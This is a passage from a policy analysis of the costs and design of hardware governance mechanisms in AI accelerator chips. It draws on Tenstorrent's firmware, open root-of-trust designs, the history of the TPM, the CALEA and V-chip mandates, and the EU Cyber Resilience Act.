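Tenstorrent is a useful test case because it sells AI accelerators and promotes open development. It publishes the firmware for its Blackhole cards, which have one controller inside the accelerator that manages memory, clock speed and heat, and another on the circuit board that handles start-up power and fans.

According to Tenstorrent's *Bootloader Architecture*, the permanent boot program inside the accelerator checks each piece of firmware against a checksum before loading it. A checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone who alters the firmware can calculate a new one. The document describes no signature check at this step, and it states that the host computer can write to any part of the external memory that holds the firmware.

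The board's controller is stricter. From version 19.0.0, once the official bootloader is installed, it rejects firmware that a developer has built and signed locally. But Tenstorrent's *Firmware Signing Key Conflict (v19.0.0+)* describes three ways around the restriction. The easiest is to remove the lock by installing an older release, such as 18.12.1.

These instructions help a developer who has locked a card by mistake, but they would also let a smuggler remove a governance mechanism from that controller. On this evidence, Blackhole would probably need new silicon to meet a root-of-trust mandate, unless the chip has protections that these documents don't describe.

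Tenstorrent could still serve developers by selling two versions of a future card. The ordinary version would reject old firmware, while the development version would accept any firmware and report this in its attestation. Caliptra already records in a chip's certificate whether the chip is in a manufacturing state or open to debugging. A regulator could then limit how many development cards each customer received.

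### Why a regulator might prefer open designs

If a government required a closed block, foreign customers, and perhaps rival governments, would have to trust that the block contained no hidden means of surveillance or control. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor's design and rules to be open source. Inspectors could compare the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. A separate processor is also small enough to audit, and its design, unlike the accelerator's, can be published without revealing the vendor's trade secrets.

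Open RTL helps outsiders check a chip even without a scan. Huang suggests sending random inputs to both the real chip and a simulation, since any difference could point to hidden circuits. Extra circuits also slow the signals they connect to, so a tester could speed up part of the chip until it failed and compare the result with the design. He acknowledges that such tests can't rule out tampering at the factory. Someone could also swap the chip for another after it left the factory.

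The usual argument for secrecy is that it slows attackers down. Huang accepts this for military equipment, where an army tracks every unit and a delay of a few days can matter. He thinks secrecy works poorly for products such as bank cards, which companies hand to potential attackers in large numbers and which must stay secure for years. AI accelerators are more like bank cards because a smuggler can buy one and study it for months, so the design should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Tamper-resistant enclosures may be an exception. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of the highest-rated ones publish little about how they work, probably because physical defences depend more on secrecy than cryptography does.

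Sharing one open block also lets companies strengthen a single design instead of many incompatible versions, as Bryankel, writing for Microsoft, argues. A flaw in the shared block could affect every vendor at once, but that risk seems worth taking for small companies, which are unlikely to find as many flaws on their own as the reviewers of Caliptra and OpenTitan have.

A small team benefits most directly from paying no licence fee, and it can read the code before committing to it. But open code comes without a warranty. Cramium kept a proprietary Arm processor beside its RISC-V core because a fatal bug could have wasted a manufacturing project costing more than $20 million. A startup would take less risk with a block that other companies had already manufactured, so the first vendors to use an open root of trust reduce the risk for later ones.

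Neither RISC-V International nor the main open-hardware groups appear to have taken a public position on requiring governance mechanisms in AI chips. RISC-V International has published *For Automakers, RISC-V Isn’t Just About Ownership* (Wasson, 2026), which urges carmakers to prioritize supplier choice, software reuse and long-term economic control. A law that required one named block would work against supplier choice.

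### A few dozen test chips

Research groups often make a small batch of chips to test an idea. Suppose a university orders 40 chips of 4 mm² each. If the mandate had no exception, the group would have to add a root of trust, install and record 40 keys, obtain a certificate and maintain an attestation service. The root of trust alone would take up 8–25% of each chip, based on the earlier estimates of 0.32–1 mm². The group would also have to repeat some of this work for its next test chip.

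The next table compares that with lighter requirements. The last three rows are based on a graduate student doing the work at $5,000 a month. The 16–32 months of work to connect a free block come from the earlier estimate for a company. The three months for a security chip on the board and the one week for a declaration are guesses.

| Requirement | Total cost | Cost per test chip |
|---|---|---|
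| Full root of trust, certificate and five years of upkeep | $4.3–$7.8 million | $107,500–$195,000 |
| Free block, without a certificate | $80,000–$160,000 | $2,000–$4,000 |
| Ready-made security chip on the board | $15,000 plus parts | $375 plus parts |
| Written declaration and list of chips | About $1,250 | About $31 |

Even the work in the second row could take up most of a doctoral student's time. A commenter on Huang's blog puts a full set of masks for a 180 nm process at under $90,000, so outside certification fees of $200,000 could be more than double the cost of the experiment's masks.

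The declaration is enough for chips this small. Together, the 40 chips have 160 mm² of silicon, a fifth of the area of one H100. If they matched the H100's performance per mm², together they would have a fifth of its performance. As with startups, an exemption should be based on total computing performance rather than the number of chips. It should also require the group to keep the chips or record who receives them.

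US export rules already require companies that make or package advanced logic chips to presume that a chip is restricted unless there are specified grounds for treating it otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, reduces those grounds for designers in countries where advanced AI chips need a licence. It also extends the licence requirement to more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. A university in one of these countries could therefore find it harder to get even a small batch of chips made on an advanced process, regardless of any governance mechanism they contained.

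If the researchers later start a company, the exemption would end when they order chips for sale. They could prepare by leaving room in the research design for a root of trust with simple connections to the rest of the chip. The company could then add the root of trust during its first commercial design, when it would have to pay for new masks anyway.

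## What the TPM requirement cost

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds keys and can attest to the software a PC started with, is the closest precedent for a root of trust that almost every maker of a product has had to include. A separate TPM chip costs about $3, or 0.4% of the price of a $700 PC, and most PCs now get the same functions from a processor they already contain. But no general law required the TPM, adoption took well over a decade, and fixing a fault could cost several times as much as the chip.

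### From specification to requirement

Embedded Computing Design's *Trusted Computing Group accelerates cybersecurity innovation as world enters IoT era* dates the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body behind the TPM standard, to 1999, when its predecessor, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, began. TCG took over in 2003. In TCG's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), some of the engineers recall that five or six competing suppliers each had a different way of connecting the TPM to the rest of the PC. Monty Wiseman says getting them to agree on one was his biggest challenge. Some governments also suspected that the chip would do harm, so the engineers spent a lot of time explaining it.

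The first versions of the TPM were not widely adopted. *Benchmarking the True Random Number Generator of TPM Chips* (2010) attributes this to poor operating system support, incompatible drivers and the chip's presence on only some new motherboards. Version 1.2 was more widely adopted because Windows Vista supported it and BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, used it to protect keys. BitLocker was released in 2007 (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, *fTPM*, 2016).

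The US Defense Department made its purchasing rule the same year. Its 3 July memo, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), required buyers to make sure that all new computers included TPM 1.2 or higher where it was available, or to justify the exception in writing. In January, Nextgov's *DOD seeks commercial encryption software* (2007) had described a plan to require a certified chip, but the memo's paragraph on TPMs doesn't mention certification.

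The rule mostly required what sellers were already doing. Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* reported in August 2007 that virtually all computers shipped to companies and governments had a TPM. The department still requires TPMs on many of its devices, according to NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024).

Consumer PCs took nine years longer. From 28 July 2016, Microsoft required PC makers to include TPM 2.0, which TCG had announced in April 2014. Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* limits the rule to new models and major hardware updates of old ones, which let makers continue selling existing models unchanged. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* quotes the company as applying the rule to "all shipping devices", but Microsoft's document is more detailed. Microsoft enforced the rule through its Windows hardware certification programme, and exempted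 small embedded devices and most servers.

Windows 11, released in October 2021, extended the requirement from new PCs to existing PCs whose owners wanted to upgrade. That was 22 years after the alliance began and 14 years after the Defense Department's memo.

Microsoft's rule applied only to PCs sold with Windows, but few PC makers could afford to sell machines without Windows, so the rule had much of the force of a law. In this respect, the TPM is better evidence about a universal mandate than FIPS 140, which a vendor can ignore by giving up government sales.

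### The price of the part

The distributor Future Electronics lists a TPM from the chipmaker Infineon at $3.36 for one and $2.80 each for 2,500 or more. DigiKey, another distributor, charges €4.47 for one chip from the same family and €2.49 each for 2,500. STMicroelectronics sells its own TPM at $3.93 for one and $2.97 each for ten or more. At $2.80, the chip adds 0.4% to the price of a $700 PC and 0.9% to that of a $300 PC (both PC prices are assumptions). If mounting and testing doubled the chip's cost, it would add 0.8% and 1.9%. Large PC makers presumably negotiate lower prices.

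On these price lists, someone who buys a single TPM pays 1.2–1.8 times as much per chip as someone who buys thousands. For a root of trust built into an accelerator, the earlier estimate was $1,005 per chip for a small vendor and $10 for a large one, a roughly 100-fold difference. The gap is much smaller for TPMs because the supplier designs and certifies the part once and recovers the money from all its customers, so even a tiny PC company benefits from the supplier's total volume.

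At $2.80 each, TPMs for an assumed 250 million new PCs would cost $700 million a year. Processor makers have removed most of that cost by running the TPM's functions as firmware in a protected part of the processor. Intel calls this Platform Trust Technology (PTT), and AMD calls it fTPM.

Raj and colleagues at Microsoft describe an early firmware TPM for Arm processors, the first implementation of TPM 2.0 of any kind. It ran faster than separate TPM chips, and Windows needed no changes to use it. Companies still have to write and maintain such firmware, but if that cost $10 million a year and covered 50 million processors, it would add $0.20 to the cost of each.

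Firmware TPMs save money but are less secure. A separate TPM has its own storage, random-number source and counters that can't go backwards. The protected area of an Arm processor didn't guarantee any of these, so the Microsoft team had to find substitutes or change how some commands worked. TCG's brief, which the firmware company AMI published as *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 Brief Introduction*, ranks separate chips first for security, then TPMs built into a larger chip, then firmware TPMs, with cost falling in roughly the same order. It warns that firmware TPMs lack tamper resistance and depend on the other software in the protected area.

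Microsoft has also tried putting a security core of its own design, Pluton, into other companies' processors. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft added a notice to its documentation that it was phasing out Pluton's TPM function on AMD and Qualcomm chips. Those PCs will go back to using a TPM in the processor maker's firmware or on a separate chip. Windows needs a TPM that behaves in the standard way, and it matters much less who designed it.

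### Who pays for certification

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) offers certification against its compliance and security requirements (TCG, *TPM 2.0*, 2026). For compliance, a supplier runs the group's test suites to show that its TPM responds to commands as the standard requires. For security, an independent laboratory evaluates the chip under Common Criteria against a profile written for TPMs. One STMicroelectronics chip has passed this evaluation for both TPM 1.2 and 2.0 at level EAL4+, on a scale from 1 to 7. It also holds a FIPS 140-2 certificate.

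The supplier bears all these costs, and the PC company buys a certified part. If certification cost $1 million in total and the supplier sold 50 million chips, it would add two cents to the cost of each chip.

An accelerator vendor that built its own root of trust couldn't pass on the work in this way. However, the TPM shows that an industry group can write a Common Criteria profile for one security function and that competing suppliers will have their products tested against it. A mandate for enforcement hardware would probably require both.

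### PCs shut out of Windows 11

Microsoft's 2016 rule did not apply to existing PCs, but the Windows 11 requirements did. Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) confirmed the new rules and told owners of ineligible PCs to stay on Windows 10, which Microsoft would support until 14 October 2025.

The market-research firm Canalys estimated that the end of support for Windows 10 could turn 240 million PCs into waste (Canalys' *The end of Windows 10 support*). The Irish Times' *Microsoft ending support for Windows 10 could send 240m PCs to landfills* (2023) adds that they could weigh 480 million kilograms, or 2 kilograms each, which suggests that Canalys was thinking mostly of laptops. The US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, put the number at up to 400 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Both figures are forecasts, and owners could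 also buy security updates until October 2028 or install another operating system. The Canalys figure is the better starting point because Canalys tracks PC sales.

The TPM requirement probably accounts for only a small part of the 240 million. Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11* explains that many PCs had a TPM that was switched off, and that Windows 11 also supports only certain processors. With few exceptions, the oldest Intel processors it supports date from 2017, and those can run a firmware TPM. Almost any PC too old to have TPM 2.0 therefore also had an unsupported processor, so dropping the TPM requirement alone would have made few more PCs eligible for Windows 11.

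If the TPM was the deciding factor for 5% of the 240 million PCs, and each had $100 of useful life left, the loss would be $1.2 billion, or $1.20 for each of the more than one billion PCs that now run Windows 11. If it was the deciding factor for all 240 million, the loss would be $24 per Windows 11 PC, nearly nine times the price of the chip. The actual loss is probably much closer to $1.20 per PC, but even that is more than a firmware TPM costs.

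An accelerator mandate could avoid this cost by applying only to new designs. If it barred older chips from licensed data centres, for example, the loss per machine would be far greater. A company with 10,000 accelerators, each still worth $10,000, would lose up to $100 million.

### Faults that appeared after sale

Once TPMs were widely used, small faults required large repair efforts. In 2022, AMD found that its firmware TPM could make some PCs freeze briefly while it exchanged data with a memory chip on the motherboard. The problem became widely noticed because Windows 11 had given people a reason to switch the TPM on.

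AMD announced the cause in March and said a fix wouldn't be ready before May. Each motherboard maker then had to distribute the fix, and some boards still lacked it when HotHardware's *AMD BIOS Updates Arrive To Resolve Ryzen TPM Stuttering Issue In Windows* reported that AMD had shipped it. In the meantime, AMD suggested turning off the firmware TPM and installing a separate one. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Issues Fix and Workaround for Ryzen's fTPM Stuttering Issues* prices these modules at $20–$170, or 7–60 times the bulk price of the chip.

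A similar fault in an accelerator could be much more expensive. A $20,000 chip that lasts five years costs its owner $333 a month, so two months out of use would waste $667, more than 200 times the price of a TPM. Brief pauses would waste far less, but if the mechanism were compulsory, the owner couldn't switch it off while waiting for a fix.

The ROCA flaw of 2017 affected the keys themselves. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. Infineon's software library chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made it practical to calculate the private key from the public one, according to CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), a page by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. The library was used in TPMs, smartcards and security tokens, including chips made as early as 2012.

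Qualys, a security company, notes that some of the affected products had FIPS 140-2 certificates and some were certified at Common Criteria EAL5+. Five years of independent testing had therefore missed a flaw in one of a TPM's main functions. CRoCS's *Public disclosure* records that the researchers told Infineon on 1 February 2017 and went public on 16 October, by which time Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had issued updates. The Register's *Never mind the WPA2 drama... Details emerge of TPM key cockup* (2017) linked the flaw to security problems with Estonia's national identity cards.

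A firmware update stopped the chips from making more weak keys but didn't repair the existing ones, so owners also had to replace those. There seems to be no reliable figure for the total cost. If a technician on $60 an hour spent 15 minutes on each PC, the labour would cost $15, about five times the price of the chip.

Replacing an accelerator's identity key would be harder. Once anyone can calculate the old key, using it to sign a request for a new certificate no longer proves that the request came from the chip, and the regulator might have to send someone to check that the chip exists. At the $10,000 per visit assumed earlier, one visit to each of 20 sites would cost a vendor with 5,000 chips $200,000, or $40 per chip.

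### Maintaining a shared design

TCG wrote the TPM 2.0 specification directly from working reference code. Raj and colleagues explain that TPM 1.2 chips had behaved slightly differently from one company to another, and that TCG intended the shared code to end this. Sharing code also meant that companies could copy the same mistakes.

In August 2026, CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) disclosed two flaws in the code, either of which could let an attacker forge attestations. Intel researchers found the flaws, which affected both Intel's and AMD's TPMs. One was in every revision of the code up to 2025, according to Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026). In that advisory, the group also told the organisations that issue certificates to TPMs to change their checks, so updating the chips was only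 part of the work.

AMD prepared fixes for dozens of processor families, and the list in its *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* goes back to the Ryzen 3000 desktop series, released in 2019. The earlier estimate for an accelerator's root of trust budgeted for five years of upkeep, at $300,000–$600,000 a year. Extending that to seven years would add $600,000–$1.2 million, or $120–$240 per chip for a vendor that sold 5,000.

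The cryptography in a TPM also becomes outdated. TPM 2.0 replaced version 1.2 partly because 1.2 supported only SHA-1, a hash function that had become too weak, and a PC built for the old version couldn't use a chip that ran only the new one. The move to quantum-resistant cryptography is already under way. In August 2026, TCG published guidance on what counts as a TPM ready for it, so that buyers can check suppliers' claims (Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026)). A mandate that named one version of a standard would become outdated in about a decade. Accelerators should be easier to move to a new version than PCs, because data centres replace them sooner.

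### China's separate module

China developed its own trusted computing technology, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), instead of relying on the common design. The TCM does a similar job to the TPM but uses Chinese cryptographic algorithms. China set up a group to develop the technology in 2006 and published a specification in December 2007, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. China has kept the TCM up to date, and the interface standard in the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020) took effect in July 2021.

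Chinese law also restricted the alternative. A 1999 regulation required state certification for encryption products, and the authorities began applying it to TPMs in 2007, according to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. ECIPE adds that only Chinese-owned companies could reportedly obtain the certificate in practice. Slides from a 2015 conference, *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China*, list TPM chips among the products that needed certification.

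Foreign manufacturers adapted in at least two ways. Microsoft's Surface computers in China used a chip from the Chinese company Nationz that was compatible with both standards, according to kurtsh (2019), a technology blogger. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* says that the TPM built into one of the company's servers is not supported in mainland China and that customers can install a small plug-in card with a TCM or a TPM instead.

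Both solutions are cheap because the security part is separate from the main processor. China proposed making the TCM compulsory in printers and other office devices, and in 2023 foreign suppliers objected to the cost of replacing the TPMs in their mid-range and high-end products. The final standard, published in September 2024, made the TCM optional.

An accelerator vendor couldn't swap out a root of trust built into its chip. If two governments insisted on different blocks, a small vendor might have to spend its $5 million twice, adding another $1,000 per chip if it sold 5,000 in all. US export controls keep the most advanced American accelerators out of China, so the problem is more likely to arise with slower chips, or with other governments that don't trust a block designed in the United States.

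### When the owner is the attacker

| | TPM in a PC | Governance mechanism in an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than a billion PCs run Windows 11 | From a few thousand chips to millions for each vendor |
| Makers | A few suppliers serve every PC company | Each vendor designs its own chip |
| Who benefits | Mainly the owner | Mainly governments and the public |
| Likely attacker | A thief or malicious software | Sometimes the owner |
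| Can the owner turn it off? | Usually | Not if the mechanism is to work |

Owners want their TPMs to work, because a TPM protects the data on a stolen laptop and lets people sign in with a short PIN. Companies were therefore buying TPMs before anyone required them. Even so, Raj and colleagues recall that many people first saw the TPM as a way for corporations to take control of users' machines. That fear has little basis as long as owners can switch the TPM off. An accelerator's licence check would take some control from the owner, so vendors and regulators should expect more resistance and slower voluntary adoption.

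The difference matters most for the firmware TPM, whose low price depends partly on assuming that attackers won't have the machine for long. In November 2026, Werling and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin showed that someone with physical possession of certain PCs could bypass the TPM's limit on wrong PIN guesses. A firmware TPM stores its count of wrong guesses outside the processor, and the protection for that count was flawed.

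AMD has confirmed the fault in its firmware and plans fixes for most of the affected chips by February 2027, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026). Some other PCs need new hardware, according to Ferreira's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (2026).

For most PC owners this is a modest risk, because a thief has to steal the machine first. An accelerator's licence allowance is also a count that must not go backwards, but a smuggler would have the chip for years. Paying $3 for a separate TPM wouldn't solve the problem, since *Not Discrete Enough* (2026) argues that separate chips have their own inherent weaknesses when used to verify what software a PC has started. The August flaws in the reference code were also easier for a machine's owner to exploit than for an outsider, who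 would first have to steal administrator rights.

The TPM's price is therefore a fair guide to the cost of a root-of-trust mandate aimed at mostly honest owners, but a poor one for enforcement hardware. Small accelerator vendors should save money in both cases by sharing a certified part, whether they license a common block such as Caliptra or put a ready-made security chip on the board, because that saving doesn't depend on who the attacker is.

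AI chips would also need upkeep, which would likely cost more than it does for TPMs. PC owners have good reason to install a security update, but accelerator owners might prefer to keep a flaw that lets them evade a limit. The vendor or regulator would have to refuse attestations from old firmware, then deal with customers whose chips no longer qualified.

The TPM precedent does not support a deadline of a year or two for new silicon. Makers of Windows PCs had 27 months between the announcement of TPM 2.0 and Microsoft's rule. They also had years of experience with version 1.2 and could buy the part from another company. An accelerator vendor starting without a root of trust might have neither that kind of experience nor a part it could buy.

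## Laws that made every manufacturer build in a function

Legislators have required every manufacturer to build in certain functions, whereas the TPM and FIPS 140 spread through purchasing rules and Microsoft's market power rather than a general law. An American law requiring a blocking function in televisions was probably cheap to obey, because makers could build on a decoder already in their sets. Complying with a law that required telephone networks to allow wiretaps used most of a $500 million public fund, and the work was still far behind schedule after nine years. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will cover many AI accelerators sold in Europe, but the technical standards for chips aren't finished.

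### CALEA and the wiretap fund

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, requires US telephone carriers to be able to intercept a customer's calls in real time when a court orders it. Carriers bought their switches, the machines that route calls, from a much smaller number of manufacturers. In practice, the manufacturers had to write new software, and the carriers had to install it and turn it on.

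The government could reimburse carriers for changing equipment installed by 1 January 1995, and Congress authorised $500 million for this. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment. The $500 million was therefore a limit on public spending, not a forecast of the law's total cost.

Carriers had until October 1998 to comply. As of that March, they had modified no equipment and the FBI had paid them nothing, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). Carriers and the FBI still disagreed about which capabilities a carrier had to provide. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, moved the deadline to June 2000. It set later deadlines, the last in June 2002, for extra functions that the FBI wanted, and granted some carriers individual extensions.

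By April 2004, the FBI had paid or committed about $450 million for manufacturers' software, but it had no agreements with carriers to use it at the FBI's priority locations, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004). FBI staff told the auditors that police couldn't properly monitor calls on switches where the software hadn't been activated, but the FBI couldn't show how much this had harmed investigations.

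It is hard to tell whether the $450 million was well spent. In 2006, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that its auditors could not judge from the FBI's cost information whether the costs were reasonable. Neither the FBI nor the FCC knew what share of carriers complied, because nobody had a complete list of carriers. In 2008, the office noted that its auditors had found the FBI bought software licences for much less than the manufacturers first proposed. An accelerator vendor's first quote for complying with a mandate might also be too high, especially if the government is paying.

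By 2006, telephone technology had changed so much that the auditors advised the FBI to reconsider whether activating the software on old landline switches was worthwhile. Congress took back over $40 million the next year, which effectively ended plans to pay more landline carriers, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The FBI spent only $4.6 million from the fund in 2006 and 2007, nearly all of it on two carriers.

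CALEA had no general exemption for small carriers, but a carrier of any size could ask the FCC to rule that a change was not "reasonably achievable". The FCC had to consider the carrier's financial resources in its decision. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, if the FCC agreed, the carrier could request reimbursement even for newer equipment. This case-by-case review is more precise than a size threshold, but a small company has to hire lawyers to use it.

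For comparison, $450 million would pay for a $5 million root of trust in each of 90 accelerator designs. A government that funded such work could avoid the FBI's mistake by paying only when production chips respond correctly to a test challenge. Delay would also do more damage with AI chips, because frontier developers replace them so quickly that a nine-year delay would miss two or three generations.

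### The V-chip

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required a V-chip in every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more sold in the United States (Congressional Research Service, 1998). The chip reads the rating that broadcasters send with a programme and blocks the programme if a parent has chosen to block that rating. Parents can also leave the function unused.

In September 1997, the FCC proposed that manufacturers include the V-chip in half their models by July 1998 and in the rest by July 1999. Manufacturers replied that they needed at least 18 months after the FCC settled the technical standard, according to CBS News' *V-Chips For The Next Generation*. The FCC adopted the standard on 12 March 1998 and moved the deadlines to July 1999 and January 2000. It did this to fit the manufacturers' design cycle, Next TV's *FCC Approves V-Chip, TV Ratings* reported. Manufacturers therefore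 had almost 16 months for the first half of their models, instead of less than four, and almost 22 months for the rest.

Forecasts of the cost varied widely. The Congressional Research Service collected press estimates of "pennies to $10", $5–$40 and "pennies per set". A spokesman for the manufacturers' association told CBS News that the cost would be very modest, perhaps $5–$20. If a television sold for $300, $5–$20 would be 1.7–6.7% of its price, and ten cents would be 0.03%.

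The lowest forecasts were probably the most accurate. The Federal Communications Commission had proposed an existing industry standard, EIA-608, which carries the rating on line 21 of the television signal, outside the visible picture. Captions for deaf viewers already used that line, and US law had required sets of the same size to decode them since 1993, so makers mostly had to add software and menus to a circuit they already bought. But no public audit seems to have measured what makers spent, so the V-chip is better evidence about deadlines than about cost.

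Few families used the V-chip. The Congressional Research Service (2007) cites a 2004 Kaiser Family Foundation survey in which 63% of parents were very concerned about what children saw in the media and 26% were somewhat concerned, but only about 15% had used the V-chip. If a third of households had children, about 5% of all households used it. Even if the function cost $1 per set, buyers as a group would have paid about $20 for each set in a home that used it.

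Governance mechanisms in AI chips don't rely on the owner's interest in the same way, because a regulator would do the checking. But a mandate that covered every accelerator would still require spending on many functions that nobody used. Putting a $3 key into each of 10 million camera chips a year would cost $30 million annually, and the regulator might never query any of them.

The V-chip rule exempted sets with small screens but had no exemption for small firms. Its first deadline covered half of a company's models, which helped companies with many models because they could start with the easiest. A company with only one model apparently had to meet the earlier date. An accelerator rule phased in by product would have the same flaw, and it would affect many chip startups because they have only one product.

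### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation 2024/2847, applies to "products with digital elements" that businesses supply on the EU market. These include chips, software and finished devices. Makers of every size have to comply.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security aims and leaves the choice of technology to the maker. Among other things, a product must have secure default settings, keep out unauthorised users and accept security updates. The maker must list the product's software components and fix security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The maker must also show that the product meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

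The CRA doesn't require a root of trust, although a vendor might well use one to meet these aims. It also protects the user, by requiring products to guard their programs against changes "not authorised by the user", whereas a licence check under a governance mandate has to resist changes that the user wants. An accelerator could therefore comply fully with the CRA and still have no useful governance mechanism.

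When the European Commission proposed the law in 2022, it estimated total compliance costs at up to about €29 billion, in a market with a turnover of €1,485 billion. That is about 2% of turnover, the top of the range that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable in typical circumstances. The average covers everything from toys to operating systems, so a startup with one chip could pay a much larger share of its turnover. The forecast can't be compared with actual spending yet, because most of the law doesn't apply until 11 December 2027.

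The CRA may also reduce the cost of a later governance mandate. The earlier estimate included $1.5–$3 million for five years of patches and an attestation service. If half of that pays for security work the CRA already requires, the mandate would cost a vendor selling in Europe $0.75–$1.5 million less, or $150–$300 less per chip at 5,000 chips. The 50% share is a guess, and a vendor that doesn't sell in Europe would save nothing.

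### The dates in force in December 2026

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, including flaws in products they sold before the law applied. The other main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A product sold before then needs to meet them only if someone later modifies it substantially.

That exemption covers individual units rather than designs, so if a vendor began selling an accelerator in 2026 and is still selling new units in 2028, the new units have to comply. Microsoft's TPM rule, by contrast, let PC makers keep selling existing models.

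In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (February 2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE called for the EU to tie the timetable to the availability of standards and to allow temporary self-assessment where appropriate. The European Commission's July guidance kept the December 2027 date (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

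Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records an amendment, in force since 2 August 2026, that links the cybersecurity rules in the EU's AI Act to the CRA. The amendment doesn't appear to change the classes or deadlines for chips.

### Which class an accelerator would fall into

The CRA puts most products in a default class and lets their makers assess them without outside help. It has stricter procedures for "important" products, which it divides into Class I and Class II, and for "critical" ones.

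Class I includes microprocessors, microcontrollers and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) with security-related functions. An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular job, and many AI accelerators are ASICs. A maker may assess its own Class I product only if it fully applies an official EU standard, or an accepted substitute, that covers the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a member state, must assess whatever the standard doesn't cover.

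Class II includes tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers, and its products always need an outside assessment. Critical products also need one for now, but the Commission can require a European cybersecurity certificate instead.

A vendor has to classify the product as a whole by its core function. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which may contain a password manager but isn't generally treated as one. Adding a critical security block to an accelerator therefore doesn't make the whole accelerator critical.

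The same regulation limits the Class I ASIC category to chips whose security functions are meant to protect "other products, networks or services beyond the ASIC itself". That arguably excludes a root of trust that only checks the accelerator's own firmware, but probably includes one that sends attestations to outsiders or secures connections to other machines. Since a root-of-trust mandate would require attestation, **an accelerator that complied would most likely be in Class I**.

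| Product | Likely class | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator that checks only its own firmware | Default | The vendor |
| Accelerator that attests to outsiders | Important, Class I | The vendor if it fully applies a suitable standard, otherwise a notified body |
| Tamper-resistant microprocessor | Important, Class II | An outside body |
| Separate TPM on the circuit board | Critical | An outside body, at the TPM supplier's expense |
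| Guarantee processor sold in its own sealed enclosure | Probably critical | An outside body |

Some products are harder to classify. Class II doesn't list ASICs, so an accelerator that resists tampering might stay in Class I unless the authorities treat it as a microprocessor. A GPU does a wider range of work than most ASICs, but it doesn't perform the central processing functions that define a microprocessor. If a vendor sells accelerators only on boards or in complete racks, the product may not count as an integrated circuit and could fall into the default class. A vendor of any of these products should ask a notified body or a national authority before tape-out.

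Chips that a cloud company makes solely for its own data centres are probably outside the CRA, because nobody supplies them on the market.

### Standards due as the chips go to the factory

Manufacturers can self-assess Class I products only if they have a standard to apply. The European standards bodies published the first one on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first standard covers general principles for managing security over a product's life. The standard for ASICs, EN 50767, is a separate project (DKE's *CRA-Normungsprojekte* (2026)).

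In July, the European Commission drafted a new timetable in its *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026). It would give the standards bodies until 31 December 2026 to adopt the chip standards and until 30 October 2027 to adopt most of the general security standards, six weeks before makers have to comply. CENELEC plans to publish *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026), the draft standard for ordinary processors, on 10 February 2027. Makers can't rely on a standard for self-assessment until it has also appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

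These dates are awkward for chip vendors. On the 36-month schedule used earlier, an accelerator launching in December 2027 started development in December 2024, when the CRA entered into force, and tapes out in December 2026, when the ASIC standard is due. The law's three-year transition is as long as a full design cycle, but vendors are spending most of that cycle without the detailed requirements. If the final standard requires a circuit that the chip lacks, the vendor will have to redesign the chip or find another way to satisfy an outside assessor.

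The assessment should be affordable if it costs about as much as the outside fees for FIPS 140-3. As with FIPS, a long wait would cost a startup far more than the fee. EU governments are supposed to aim to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, but a rush of applications in late 2027 could still produce a queue like the one FIPS applicants faced.

Passing the assessment wouldn't show that a chip could resist a smuggler. The draft for ordinary processors either makes no claim on the Common Criteria scale for resistance to attack or offers assurance at AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level. The draft for tamper-resistant processors covers levels 2 and 3 (CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026)). Chips designed for level 4 or higher, including trusted platform modules (TPMs), belong in the critical class.

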